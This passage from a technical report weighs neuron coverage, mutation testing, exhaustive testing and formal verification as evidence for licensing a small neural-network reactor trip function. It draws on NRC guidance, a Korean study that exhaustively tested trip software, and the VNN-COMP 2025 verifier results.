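Here *a* is the list of neuron outputs for the test, *μ* is the list of their averages over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each neuron varies and how closely each pair moves together. Take two neurons that each average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and have a correlation of 0.8. Outputs of 1.5 and 1.5 have a surprise of 1.05, while outputs of 1.5 and 0.5 have a surprise of 3.16. Each output is 0.5 from its average in both cases, but the second surprise is higher because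 these two neurons rarely move in opposite directions.

Surprise has no upper limit, so the tester has to set one before calculating coverage as a percentage. If the tester sets the limit at 5 and divides the range from 0 to 5 into five equal buckets, these two tests reach two of them, so surprise coverage is 40 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues proposed the layer-wise criterion NLC (Neural Coverage) in 2023 to do away with thresholds and buckets. For a layer of *m* neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all the entries in the covariance matrix of the test outputs:

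NLC of a layer = (1 ÷ *m*²) × Σ |covariance of neuron *i* and neuron *j*|

The total is the sum over the layers. For the three tests, the first layer contributes 0.016 and the second 0.087, for a total of 0.102. The criteria respond differently if the developer doubles A in the harmless way described above:

| Criterion | Score for tests 1 to 3 | Score after doubling A |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
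| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| Multisection coverage, *k* = 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 0% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 2 of 2 pairs | 2 of 2 pairs |
| NLC | 0.102 | 0.121 |

NLC has a more serious problem as a rule for when to stop testing, because adding tests can lower its score. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that outputs +10 and −10 in two tests, with a variance of 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce the variance, and so the score, to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests with +5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last.

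The effect also appears on real networks. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and recalculated NLC for three image classifiers. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.8 to 4.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and by 7.5 to 10.4 per cent on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection. The last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of every total, so the other layers hardly affected the score. NLC also has no maximum, so a reviewer can't tell whether a score of 0.102 means high or low coverage.

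### Paths through the network

Path coverage is the strictest structural criterion for ordinary code, since it requires a test for every sequence of branches. In a ReLU network, the equivalent of a path is the pattern of which neurons are on and which are off. The invented network has 32 hidden neurons, so it has at most 2³² patterns, or about 4.3 billion.

Most of those patterns can't occur. Each neuron in the first layer switches at a flat boundary that cuts through the four-dimensional space of inputs. Sixteen flat boundaries divide that space into at most

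1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517 regions.

Within one region, the first layer's outputs are linear functions of the four inputs. The second layer's neurons therefore switch at flat boundaries too, and divide each region into at most 2,517 pieces. The whole network has at most 2,517² = 6,335,289 linear regions, or about 0.15 per cent of the 4.3 billion patterns.

At 3,000 runs per second, the plant's processor could run 6.3 million tests in about 35 minutes. Finding an input in each region is harder, because random inputs seldom land in the small ones. Even one test per region would not be enough, because the network's estimate is linear within a region while the correct ratio is curved. The two could agree at the tested point and differ by more than 0.10 near the region's edge.

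Counting patterns stops being informative for large networks. Ma and colleagues recorded which neuron had the highest output in each layer and counted the distinct combinations across layers. When they ran 5,000 ImageNet images through two classifiers with about 16,000 and 94,000 neurons, they found 4,999 combinations in each. Nearly every image produced a new combination, so the score was almost the same as the number of tests.

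### Do higher scores find more faults?

The early evidence in favour came mostly from adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to make a network err. Ma and colleagues started with the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added 10,000 adversarial ones. For LeNet-4, a classifier with 148 neurons, the scores changed as follows:

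| Criterion | Original images | With images from the JSMA attack | With images from the Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multisection coverage, *k* = 10,000 | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |

Ma and colleagues took the increases as a sign that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. However, the enlarged sets had twice as many images, and any new images would probably have produced some of the increase. The experiment had no comparison set with 10,000 extra ordinary images to measure that effect. The last row is also awkward for their interpretation, because adding 10,000 images from the Carlini–Wagner attack did not change the score.

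*Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison for language models. Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on five transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that only contained random noise. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than the noisy ones. They conclude that coverage rises largely because the inputs are new, whether or not they cause errors. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs produced slightly more of them, a gain reported as 4.56 per cent in the abstract and 3.35 per cent in the introduction.

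The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that experiments found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the share of natural inputs that a network misclassifies. Li and colleagues had offered an explanation in 2019. If a criterion divides the neurons' outputs finely, natural inputs occupy very little of the resulting space, while adversarial inputs are spread all over it. A search for adversarial inputs therefore raises coverage while it finds errors, but the higher coverage isn't the reason it finds them.

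Deliberately increasing coverage can even do harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues tried it in 2020 and, according to a summary by Kim and colleagues, found that the generated inputs may be less natural and that coverage can correlate negatively with fault detection. Yan and colleagues found in the same year that higher coverage did not reliably indicate a better network. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that coverage was also a poor guide to which tests a developer should run first.

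Surprise coverage has done better. The 2025 survey reports that it correlates positively with error detection, which is plausible because networks tend to make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. Ren and colleagues also found that coverage usually rose with the variety of the test set, in 26 of 33 configurations when they varied the distribution of the inputs and in 30 of 33 when they varied the categories. However, a developer can measure variety more easily without looking inside the network.

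All these experiments used image classifiers or language models. Coverage might behave differently in a network with four inputs and 32 hidden neurons, but an applicant who relied on that difference would have to test for it experimentally.

### Covered statements and covered neurons

Code coverage is itself a weak predictor of fault detection. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. Among suites with the same number of tests, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the share of planted faults detected. Kim and colleagues add that a stricter criterion isn't guaranteed in theory to find more faults, and that experiments haven't settled whether it does. Rejecting neuron coverage for this weakness would be unfair, because the accepted criteria share it.

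The stronger reason to treat the two differently is that a developer learns different things from a gap in each. If a statement in code was never executed, no test can have revealed a fault in it, and somebody wrote it for a reason that a reviewer can look up. Each of the four explanations that NASA's *SWE-189* gives for uncovered code therefore leads to a specific action.

A neuron that stays off in every test is the closest equivalent to code that no test runs. Neuron A is off in tests 1 and 3, so a developer who ran only those two could change A's weight in C from 2 to 200 without changing either result. The developer could list the neurons that were never on, or never off, to find which weights or switches the tests had not exercised. The invented network has 32 hidden neurons with two states each, so a reviewer could read all 64 entries.

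However, a tester learns less from activating a neuron than from executing a line of code. When a test executes the comparison with 16.5 megapascals, the tester can check the result against a requirement. A single neuron has no requirement, so its output can't be right or wrong by itself. The tester knows only that the neuron's weights affected an estimate. Even if that estimate was within its error limits, the error in one neuron's contribution might have cancelled the error in another's, and the errors might not cancel for the next input.

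The percentage is also harder to interpret. Full branch coverage means the same in every program, but 60 per cent multisection coverage means little without the value of *k*, the training data and the network's shape. A reviewer therefore has no figure from other projects to use as a target. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the network with 94,000 neurons reached 22.8 per cent on the original ImageNet images and the one with 16,000 reached 13.5 per cent, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) examined six measures on ten networks to see how the scores vary with depth and settings.

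### Diversity of the test inputs

If coverage mainly responds to variety, a developer could measure the variety of the inputs directly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this idea in a study published in 2023, with five networks and four sets of images. One of their diversity measures was a much better guide to fault detection than the coverage criteria, and it took less time to calculate. It is called geometric diversity. Each test becomes a row of numbers in a table *V*, and

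geometric diversity = det(*V Vᵀ*),

where det stands for the determinant. The result is large when the rows point in different directions and close to zero when two rows are nearly alike. For tests 1 and 2 above, with flow and heat flux as the two numbers, it is (0.8 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.4)² = 0.102. If the tester replaces test 2 with a near copy of test 1, with a flow of 0.8 and a heat flux of 0.5, it falls to 0.006.

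This works for images because a program can extract hundreds of features from each one. It would fail for the trip function, which has only four inputs. The determinant is always zero when there are more tests than numbers per test, so any set of five or more tests would have a diversity of zero.

Other diversity measures also depend on choices that a reviewer might question. Kim and colleagues used a clustering method that sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into 40 clusters. Forty images, one from each cluster, would represent the variety of the full set, but few people would accept 40 tests in place of 10,000 for a safety function.

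The trip function's inputs are physical quantities, so the developer can measure coverage using the 625 combinations of pressure, flow, temperature and heat flux from the operating domain. If no test covers a combination, a reviewer can see which reactor conditions the tests have missed. An image classifier has no comparable list, which is one reason researchers began measuring coverage inside the network.

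### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing is more direct. The developer makes copies of a program, plants one fault in each, and runs the tests on them. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and a test kills it by detecting the fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Two mutants of the conventional trip unit have already appeared, one that replaces OR with AND and one that replaces it with "exclusive or". The four MC/DC tests kill the first but not the second, so they score 50 per cent. Tests of all eight combinations kill both and score 100 per cent. The developer can see from the surviving mutant that the four tests lack a case where pressure is both high and rising rapidly.

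A developer can mutate a network before or after training. DeepMutation, an early method from 2018, includes mutations that directly change the trained network. In the three-neuron example, such a mutation might reduce A's weight in C from 2 to 1. Test 2 then gives C = 0.4 instead of 0.7, while tests 1 and 3 are unaffected because A is off in both. These mutants take little compute to create, but they don't resemble the mistakes developers usually make, because developers don't set the weights by hand.

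Mutations before training change the data or the training program. *MuFF* (2025) describes those of the tool DeepCrime as more realistic, because its developers took them from real faults, but also as expensive, because each mutant needs a new training run. For the invented network, a developer might plant these faults:

| Planted fault | Tests that should detect it |
|---|---|
| The training data lack all cases with flow below 30% | Error limits at low flow |
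| Some training cases have flow and heat flux swapped | Error limits, and response to heat flux |
| The physics results for one pressure band are 15% too high | Error limits in that band |
| Training stops far too early | Error limits in most of the domain |

The first of these is a good way to check the test data. If a data script has dropped the low-flow cases from the tests as well, the mutant will pass every test, and the developer will learn that the tests can't detect a fault at low flow. Neuron coverage could easily be 100 per cent in the same situation.

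A mutant can survive good tests if the planted fault does little harm. Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier with DeepCrime, and the original test images killed only 44 of them. Some of the other 57 may have survived for this reason. Kim and colleagues then altered the images slightly without changing the network's predictions, and the altered images killed 46, which is too small a difference to rank the two sets. They used mutants partly because nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks. Without one, it is uncertain how well a mutation score predicts whether tests will detect real faults.

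Like every other test based on the physics code, mutation testing can't expose an error in that code.

### When retraining changes the answer

Training usually starts with random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) explains that a mutant and the original may therefore give different results on a test even if the planted fault did not cause the difference.

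DeepCrime deals with this by training several copies of both the original and the mutant and comparing their accuracy statistically. That helps, but the result still depends on which copies the tester happens to train. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison with many groups of copies. The method classed networks with no planted fault as mutants in 6 per cent of cases.

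A second difficulty is that adding tests can make a killed mutant count as surviving again. Suppose the original network meets its error limits in 90 of 100 low-flow tests, and a mutant trained without low-flow data meets them in 80. The tester then adds 100 high-flow tests, where the mutant does better because its training concentrated on those conditions. If the original passes 80 of these and the mutant 90, both have now passed 170 of 200 and no longer differ in accuracy. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, propose a rule based on Fisher's exact test to prevent such reversals.

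Fisher's test calculates how likely an uneven split is to occur by chance. Suppose a tester trains five faulty networks and five sound ones, and four of the ten fail a particular test. If the planted fault made no difference, the chance that all four failing networks would be faulty ones is 5 in 210, or 1 in 42.

A tester can also report a probability instead of a simple yes or no. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) defines the killing probability of a test as

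killing probability = (trained copies of the mutant that the test kills) ÷ (all trained copies).

If a developer trains 20 networks without low-flow data and a test at 20 per cent flow kills 14 of them, the test's killing probability is 0.70. The developer should calculate the same figure for 20 networks retrained with no planted fault. A result of 0.65 would mean that the test reacts mostly to retraining, while 0.05 would mean that it detects the missing data.

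For the trip function, the error limits remove much of the randomness. Suppose the correct ratio at some condition is 1.32, and sound networks from different training runs estimate anything between 1.25 and 1.38. The requirement allows any estimate from 1.12 to 1.42, so all of these networks pass, and a mutant fails only if its estimate is outside that range. A tester who counted every changed trip decision as a kill would also kill sound networks, because some of them trip at this condition and others don't.

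The computing time is also manageable for such a small network. Twenty planted faults with 20 training runs each would need 400 runs, which one computer could finish in less than a day and a half at five minutes per run. A developer whose network takes a week to train would have to use far fewer mutants or the kind that needs no retraining.

### Making the case to a reviewer

An applicant could not reasonably offer a neuron coverage percentage as evidence that the tests are likely to find faults, because the experiments suggest otherwise. The NRC rejected even statement coverage as too weak, although it at least exposes code that no test has run. NLC would be even harder to defend, because the same tests can give different scores and there is no score at which testing is complete. The evidence for surprise coverage is better, but it comes from much larger networks with a different purpose,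 and the applicant would have to justify the upper limit and the number of buckets.

Mutation testing is more promising. An applicant could propose coverage of the operating domain as the main criterion and use planted faults to check whether the tests are sensitive enough. A list of the neurons that were never on or never off could support both. The list takes almost no effort to produce, and the applicant would only need to claim that it finds weights or switches the tests have not exercised. Planted faults are not a structural coverage measure in the guide's sense, so the applicant should openly present them as an alternative method, which the NRC allows.

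Before anyone runs a test, the test plan should include details such as the planted faults, the number of training runs, and the killing probability that counts as a detection. Someone who did not train the network should choose the faults, because a developer could choose only those that the tests are sure to catch. A reviewer should also expect some faults to be small. A mutant with 90 per cent of its training data missing is easy to kill, so one that lacks only the cases below 15 per cent flow is a much better measure of the tests.

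The applicant also has to explain why each surviving mutant passed the tests. Sometimes the tests missed a region, and the developer can add cases there. Other times, the mutant may still satisfy every requirement despite the planted fault, so it should pass. To be sure of this, the developer would have to know that the mutant meets its limits at every input in the domain, including untested ones.

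## Checking a property for every possible input

A developer can check whether a network meets a requirement at every input by running every input the sensors can produce or by using formal verification. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. Running every input is easier to explain to a reviewer, but it works only when there are few enough inputs to run.

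### Running all the inputs

A pressure can take infinitely many values, but the network receives only the numbers that come out of the converter between the sensor and the computer. Suppose that each converter in the example produces 12-bit numbers. Each of the four inputs then has 4,096 possible values, and the network has

4,096⁴ = 2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴

possible inputs. At one microsecond each, one processor would need 8.9 years to run them all, while 1,000 processors would need about 3.3 days. That is a reasonable expense for a safety function. With 16-bit converters, however, there would be 65,536 times as many inputs, and 1,000 processors would need about 585 years.

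The plant's processor is too slow to check every possible input. At 3,000 runs per second, it would need nearly 3,000 years, so the tester would have to use faster computers, which may round numbers differently.

Supplying the correct answers is even harder, because at ten minutes per case the physics calculation would take more than 5 billion years of computer time. Exhaustive runs therefore cannot check the network's error limits, but they can check the three properties that can be checked without the correct ratio. A program can check the response to heat flux by holding the other three inputs fixed, stepping through the 4,096 values of heat flux in order, and confirming that the estimate never rises. Checking stability takes more bookkeeping. A change of 0.2 per cent of the range is about eight steps in either direction, so each input combination has up to 17⁴ = 83,521 combinations in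 its neighbourhood, including itself. The program only has to track the highest and lowest estimates in each neighbourhood.

### Units that remember earlier inputs

The network has no memory, so its estimate depends only on the current inputs. Many other units in a channel do have memory, and a tester has to cover their stored values as well as their inputs.

Testing every case is still practical when a unit has a small memory. If the conventional trip unit keeps its signal on until an operator resets it, it has two states, which doubles the number of cases. A unit that calculates the rate of rise from two 12-bit pressure readings has about 17 million (2²⁴) possible pairs, which a computer can test in 17 seconds at one microsecond each. But a filter that stores the last ten readings has about 10³⁶ (2¹²⁰) possible histories, too many for any computer to test.

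The developer can keep such filters outside the unit that contains the network, but a filter can still increase the number of possible inputs to the network. The average of ten 12-bit readings has 40,951 possible values instead of 4,096. With four filtered inputs, checking every combination on 1,000 processors would take about 89 years instead of 3.3 days. Rounding each average back to 12 bits before it enters the network would avoid this but lose a little precision.

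### The Korean study of 706 million tests

*Development of Software Test-based Reliability Assessment Method* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports an exhaustive test of conventional trip software from IDiPS-RPS, a digital reactor protection system developed in South Korea. The test covered one of the system's 19 trip functions, the one that shuts the reactor down when pressure in the pressurizer (the vessel that controls coolant pressure) falls too low.

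The function is more complicated than the invented trip unit. At full power it trips when pressure is below 1,779 pounds per square inch (psi), but operators lower this setpoint in steps as they shut the plant down. A timer limits how soon they can lower it again, and they can bypass the trip at low pressure. The program therefore stores a good deal of information about past events.

Lee and colleagues dealt with this memory by treating the program's internal variables as additional inputs. They built a software copy of the plant controller's processor, wrote each combination of inputs and internal values directly into its memory, ran the compiled program, and read the trip signal. With this method, the tester doesn't have to run the long sequences of pressures that would lead to each internal state, but must identify every state that matters.

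They also needed to test only a narrow band of pressures below the setpoint. In their simulation of the largest pipe break, the pressure was at most 5.1 psi below the setpoint when the program first had to respond, because any larger drop would have taken longer than the interval between two readings.

This left 705,892,684 cases, and the program tripped in all of them. The tests took 76 hours on 16 logical processors, or about 6 milliseconds of processor time per case.

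The result is strong evidence that the program trips when it should, within the assumptions that produced the cases. But every case required a trip, so the tests did not check for needless shutdowns, and a program that always tripped would also have passed. Lee and colleagues also point out that the operating system might fail to start the trip program, or that a hardware fault might affect it, and that testing on their software copy of the processor could not reveal either problem.

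Seo et al. (2020), who worked on the same project, concluded in *Experimental approach to evaluate software reliability in hardware-software integrated environment* that interactions between hardware and software make exhaustive testing on the real hardware far from practical. They tested the most important cases instead.

In a follow-up, *Exhaustive testing of safety-critical software for reactor protection system* (2020), Lee, Lee and colleagues automated the search for test cases. They translated the program's logic diagram into a formula and used a solver to find the combinations of values that produce the desired output. A mistake in the diagram could carry over into the tests, so a developer would still need tests written from the requirements.

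### What the NRC accepts from complete testing

Complete testing can make licensing easier. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how agency staff should review the risk of a common-cause failure, in which a hidden design defect disables several channels at once. If testing shows that all such defects have been found and corrected, reviewers can stop considering that failure, and the applicant does not need a diverse backup system to deal with it.

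This is Revision 9, dated May 2024, and it was still the latest revision in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* on August 11, 2026. The NRC expects the tests to cover:

- every combination of inputs and "every possible sequence of inputs", with an exception for unused inputs that the system can force to a safe state;
- for analogue inputs, every combination over the whole operating range, along with defined values above and below it;
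- every path through the logic and every change between operating modes;
- correct outputs, established in advance, for every case.

The tested system must accurately represent the one the plant will install, and the results must account for needless actuations as well as failures to act. The NRC recognises that only fairly simple designs can meet this standard.

The conventional trip unit could come close to meeting the listed conditions, because a tester can run all eight combinations in both its tripped and untripped states. The Korean study would fall short, since it omitted the cases that should not trip. The neural trip function fails the last condition. Its developer could run all 2⁴⁸ inputs in a few days but could not supply the correct output for each. Rounding the outputs or relaxing the tolerance would not help, because the developer would still need a correct value to compare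 each output with.

The NRC also allows applicants to address common-cause failure by means other than diversity and testing. An applicant has to identify which causes of failure the approach addresses, explain how, and provide a technical basis. A formal proof might qualify if the applicant can show which design errors it excludes.

### Bounding the output of a small network

Formal verification calculates how high or low the output can go across a whole range of inputs. A network with two neurons is enough to show how:

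*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and *y* is the larger minus the smaller, so *y* can never exceed 1. A verifier has to establish this from the arithmetic, without relying on a person to notice it.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through each step. Since *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, and its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of *b* − *a*. Adding the two intervals gives a *y* between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose, because interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. For *y* to reach 2, *a* would have to exceed *b* by 1 while *b* exceeded *a* by 1, which is impossible.

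Linear bounds preserve some of that connection. Let *z* be the sum inside a neuron, with a lowest value *l* below zero and a highest value *u* above zero. On a graph, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) ÷ (*u* − *l*).

For both neurons here, *l* is −1 and *u* is 1, so the upper bound is (*z* + 1) ÷ 2. Adding the bounds gives

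*y* ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1) ÷ 2 + (*b* − *a* + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which completes the proof. Similar lines underneath each ReLU give lower bounds. In a deeper network, the verifier combines such lines layer by layer until it has a bound on the output in terms of the original inputs.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Case splitting removes the approximation by dividing the inputs into cases where the network is a linear formula. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second neuron outputs zero and *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first neuron outputs zero and *y* = *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1.

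Linear bounds proved this property, but they fail to prove others, such as the requirement that *y* never exceeds *a* + *b*. The linear bound allows *y* to be 1 when both inputs are 0, so it cannot rule out a violation. Splitting proves the requirement, because *y* − *a* − *b* equals −2*b* in one case and −2*a* in the other, and neither can be positive.

| Method | Highest *y* it allows | Highest *y* − *a* − *b* it allows |
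|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 1 |
| Case splitting | 1 | 0 |

Splitting on every neuron could mean checking all 4.3 billion on-off patterns of the invented trip network. Verifiers avoid most of them by splitting only when they have to. They first calculate bounds for the whole range and stop if those bounds prove the property. Otherwise, they divide the problem and repeat the calculation on each part.

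A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. Take the neuron from the start of the report, with weights of 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −1.2 and a bias of 0.1. When all four scaled inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its sum ranges from −1.6 to 1.2, so the neuron may be on or off. If the pressure is at most 0.5 and the heat flux at least 0.9, the highest possible sum is

0.40 + 0 + 0.30 − 1.08 + 0.10 = −0.28.

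The neuron is off throughout that part of the domain, so the verifier no longer has to consider both cases. Dividing the input ranges works well for a network with four inputs, but splitting on neurons is usually more practical when the input is an image with thousands of pixels.

The verifier either proves the property, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time. The developer can immediately run a counterexample on the plant's program as an ordinary test.

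The properties of the trip function can be checked this way after some preparation. To check the response to heat flux, the developer joins two copies of the network that share pressure, flow and temperature but have different heat fluxes. The verifier must then prove that the copy with the higher heat flux never gives the higher estimate. The combined network has 64 hidden neurons and five inputs. A simpler property might require the channel to trip whenever flow is below 30 per cent and heat flux is above 90 per cent, provided that a trip is physically necessary everywhere in that region.

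### From Reluplex to the 2025 competition

In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that made such proofs practical for a realistic safety function. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, with rules for ReLU neurons. Reluplex first finds a solution to the linear part of the network, then tries to repair any neuron whose output does not match its input. It splits on a neuron only when repeated repairs fail.

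They applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, about 13,000 weights, and five inputs that describe the two aircraft. Each network scores five possible turn instructions, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a limit whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few did not finish.

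The same networks remain a standard test. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, gave verifiers 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. The competition's 16 regular benchmarks included much larger networks too:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Inputs | Problems | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
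| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |

The organisers ran seven tools on cloud computers of equal cost. On the regular benchmarks, the tools solved these numbers of problems:

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Total solved |
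|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 1,872 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 1,439 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 1,101 |

NeuralSAT solved 95 per cent as many problems as the winner, and PyRAT 81 per cent. These percentages do not show what share of all the competition's problems each tool solved. The competition score does not show this either, because a tool that does better than its rivals on a benchmark receives full marks for it, even if most of the problems remain unsolved. The number of problems solved also depends heavily on sentence classification, which could account for as much as 42 per cent of the winner's total.

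The closest benchmark to the trip function is cersyve, whose networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and describe control systems with two to six state variables. A verifier must prove its safety properties over the entire permitted range of states, much as a developer would want for the trip function. The invented network has four inputs and 369 weights, fewer weights than any network in cersyve, so current tools could probably handle it.

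The latest results available for this report are from 2025. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced that the next results would appear on July 24 and 25, 2026.

None of the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 competition concerns a nuclear plant. The closest cover the power grid and the wear of aircraft components, and the aircraft benchmark includes monotonic properties like the one for heat flux. The available evidence from 2025 and 2026 also contains no formal proof for a reactor protection or thermal-hydraulic network. Network size is unlikely to be the reason, since the critical heat flux network that Le Corre and colleagues gave as an example has 8,471 weights, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network has. Deciding what to prove is probably harder, because experts do not always know how the critical heat flux should behave where measurements are missing.

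### Larger networks and wider ranges

Proofs become harder as networks grow, and probably no method is fast for every network. One competition benchmark consists of logic puzzles translated into ReLU networks, where a network violates the property being checked exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide every property of every ReLU network could therefore solve all puzzles of this kind quickly, which no known method can do.

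The range of inputs matters as much as the size of the network. When a tool verifies an image network with millions of weights, the proof usually covers only tiny changes to a single picture. In one benchmark, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a result is no evidence that the tool could prove a property for every image the camera might capture.

A developer can make the task easier by keeping the network small, or by training it in a way that keeps the bounds tight. The CORA team supplied the competition with networks trained with two such methods. The developer can also verify each of the 625 combinations in the operating domain separately and in parallel.

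If the verifier runs out of time on a few combinations, exhaustive testing can cover them. With 12-bit inputs, one combination contains about 450 billion cases, which 1,000 processors can run in less than eight minutes at one microsecond per case. Designers can instead make the channel trip throughout any combination that remains unproven, but this is practical only for combinations in which the reactor seldom operates.

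### Mistakes in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 answers from SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The other four tools had no recorded errors. SobolBox is a special case because it checks only a sample of inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes that answer as high-confidence but unsound, meaning it can be wrong.

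A tool with a clean record may still have missed violations. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that demonstrates it. If every tool missed the same violation, none would lose points.

Two benchmarks address this weakness by using problems with known answers. In SoundnessBench, every network contains a violation that is hard to find, so any claimed proof probably results from a bug. Only half of the logic puzzles in the other benchmark are solvable. A nuclear developer could similarly use the planted faults from mutation testing, by giving the verifier a network known to overestimate the ratio at low flow and checking that it finds the error.

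The developer should also use two verifiers with different methods and separately written code. The best remedy would be for the verifier to produce a record of each proof that a much simpler program can check, so that a reviewer would have to trust only the checker. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such records as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### When exact arithmetic meets real processors

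Many proofs assume the network's arithmetic is exact, but the plant's processor rounds after almost every step. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that this rounding can invalidate a proof. A verifier had certified that small changes to certain images would not alter a network's classification, but Jia and Rinard found changes within the certified limits that did alter it when the network ran on a computer. They also constructed networks whose rounding errors caused another verifier to give wrong results.

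The same difficulty arose in the 2025 competition. Some counterexamples violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another, which the organisers had not seen in earlier years. They therefore scored the competition a second time, accepting violations within a tolerance of one millionth. In the second scoring, the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA, and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox.

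A safety margin largely solves this problem for the trip function. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding normally changes the result of each operation by at most about one part in 17 million. An engineer can add up these errors through the network to find the most the rounded estimate can differ from the exact one. If that difference is 0.0001, the verifier should prove that the estimate stays below 1.2999, rather than 1.3, wherever the channel must trip. A calculation that allows for additions in any order still holds if the compiler rearranges them. PyRAT instead accounts for floating-point rounding inside the verifier.

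The margin does not cover undefined values such as "not a number", so the developer still needs the unit tests for invalid inputs.

### Proving the right statement

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. If the plant's scaling constants did not match the ones used in training, the channel's estimates would be wrong, but a proof about the network alone would still be valid. Adding the scaling and the trip comparison to the verified model removes this gap. Scaling is multiplication and addition, so it can be an extra layer of the network. Several competition benchmarks extend their networks in this way to include parts of the surrounding system.

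The developer should also prove more than one property. The limit on error is the hardest, because the correct ratio comes from a long physics calculation that a verifier cannot easily include. A developer can partly get around this by combining proofs with calculated cases. Suppose the network's estimate is at most 0.05 too high at a calculated point. If the verifier proves that the estimate rises by at most 0.03 anywhere in a small region around that point, and engineers show that the correct ratio falls by at most 0.02 there, the estimate can be at most

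0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10

too high throughout the region. The proof now covers every input in the region, although its conclusion depends on the engineers' limit for the physics.

The regions have to be small because, near a ratio of 1.3 at full power, a change of 2.5 percentage points in heat flux alone moves the correct ratio by about 0.03, which is too much. With 100 values for each input, the regions would be about the right size, but there would be 100 million of them. At ten minutes per case, the physics calculations would take 19 years on 100 computers. The developer could use small regions only near the setpoint, where errors can change the trip decision, and rely on sampled tests elsewhere.

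## Estimating the probability of failure from tests

Sampled tests leave most of the operating domain untested. But if a tester draws them at random from the events that will occur in service, the results support a numerical claim about how often the channel will fail. In this method, called statistical testing, the tester chooses a failure probability to rule out, calculates how many tests that takes, and stops when the channel has passed them all. The method doesn't require looking inside the channel, so it works the same way for three lines of code as for a neural network with 369 weights.

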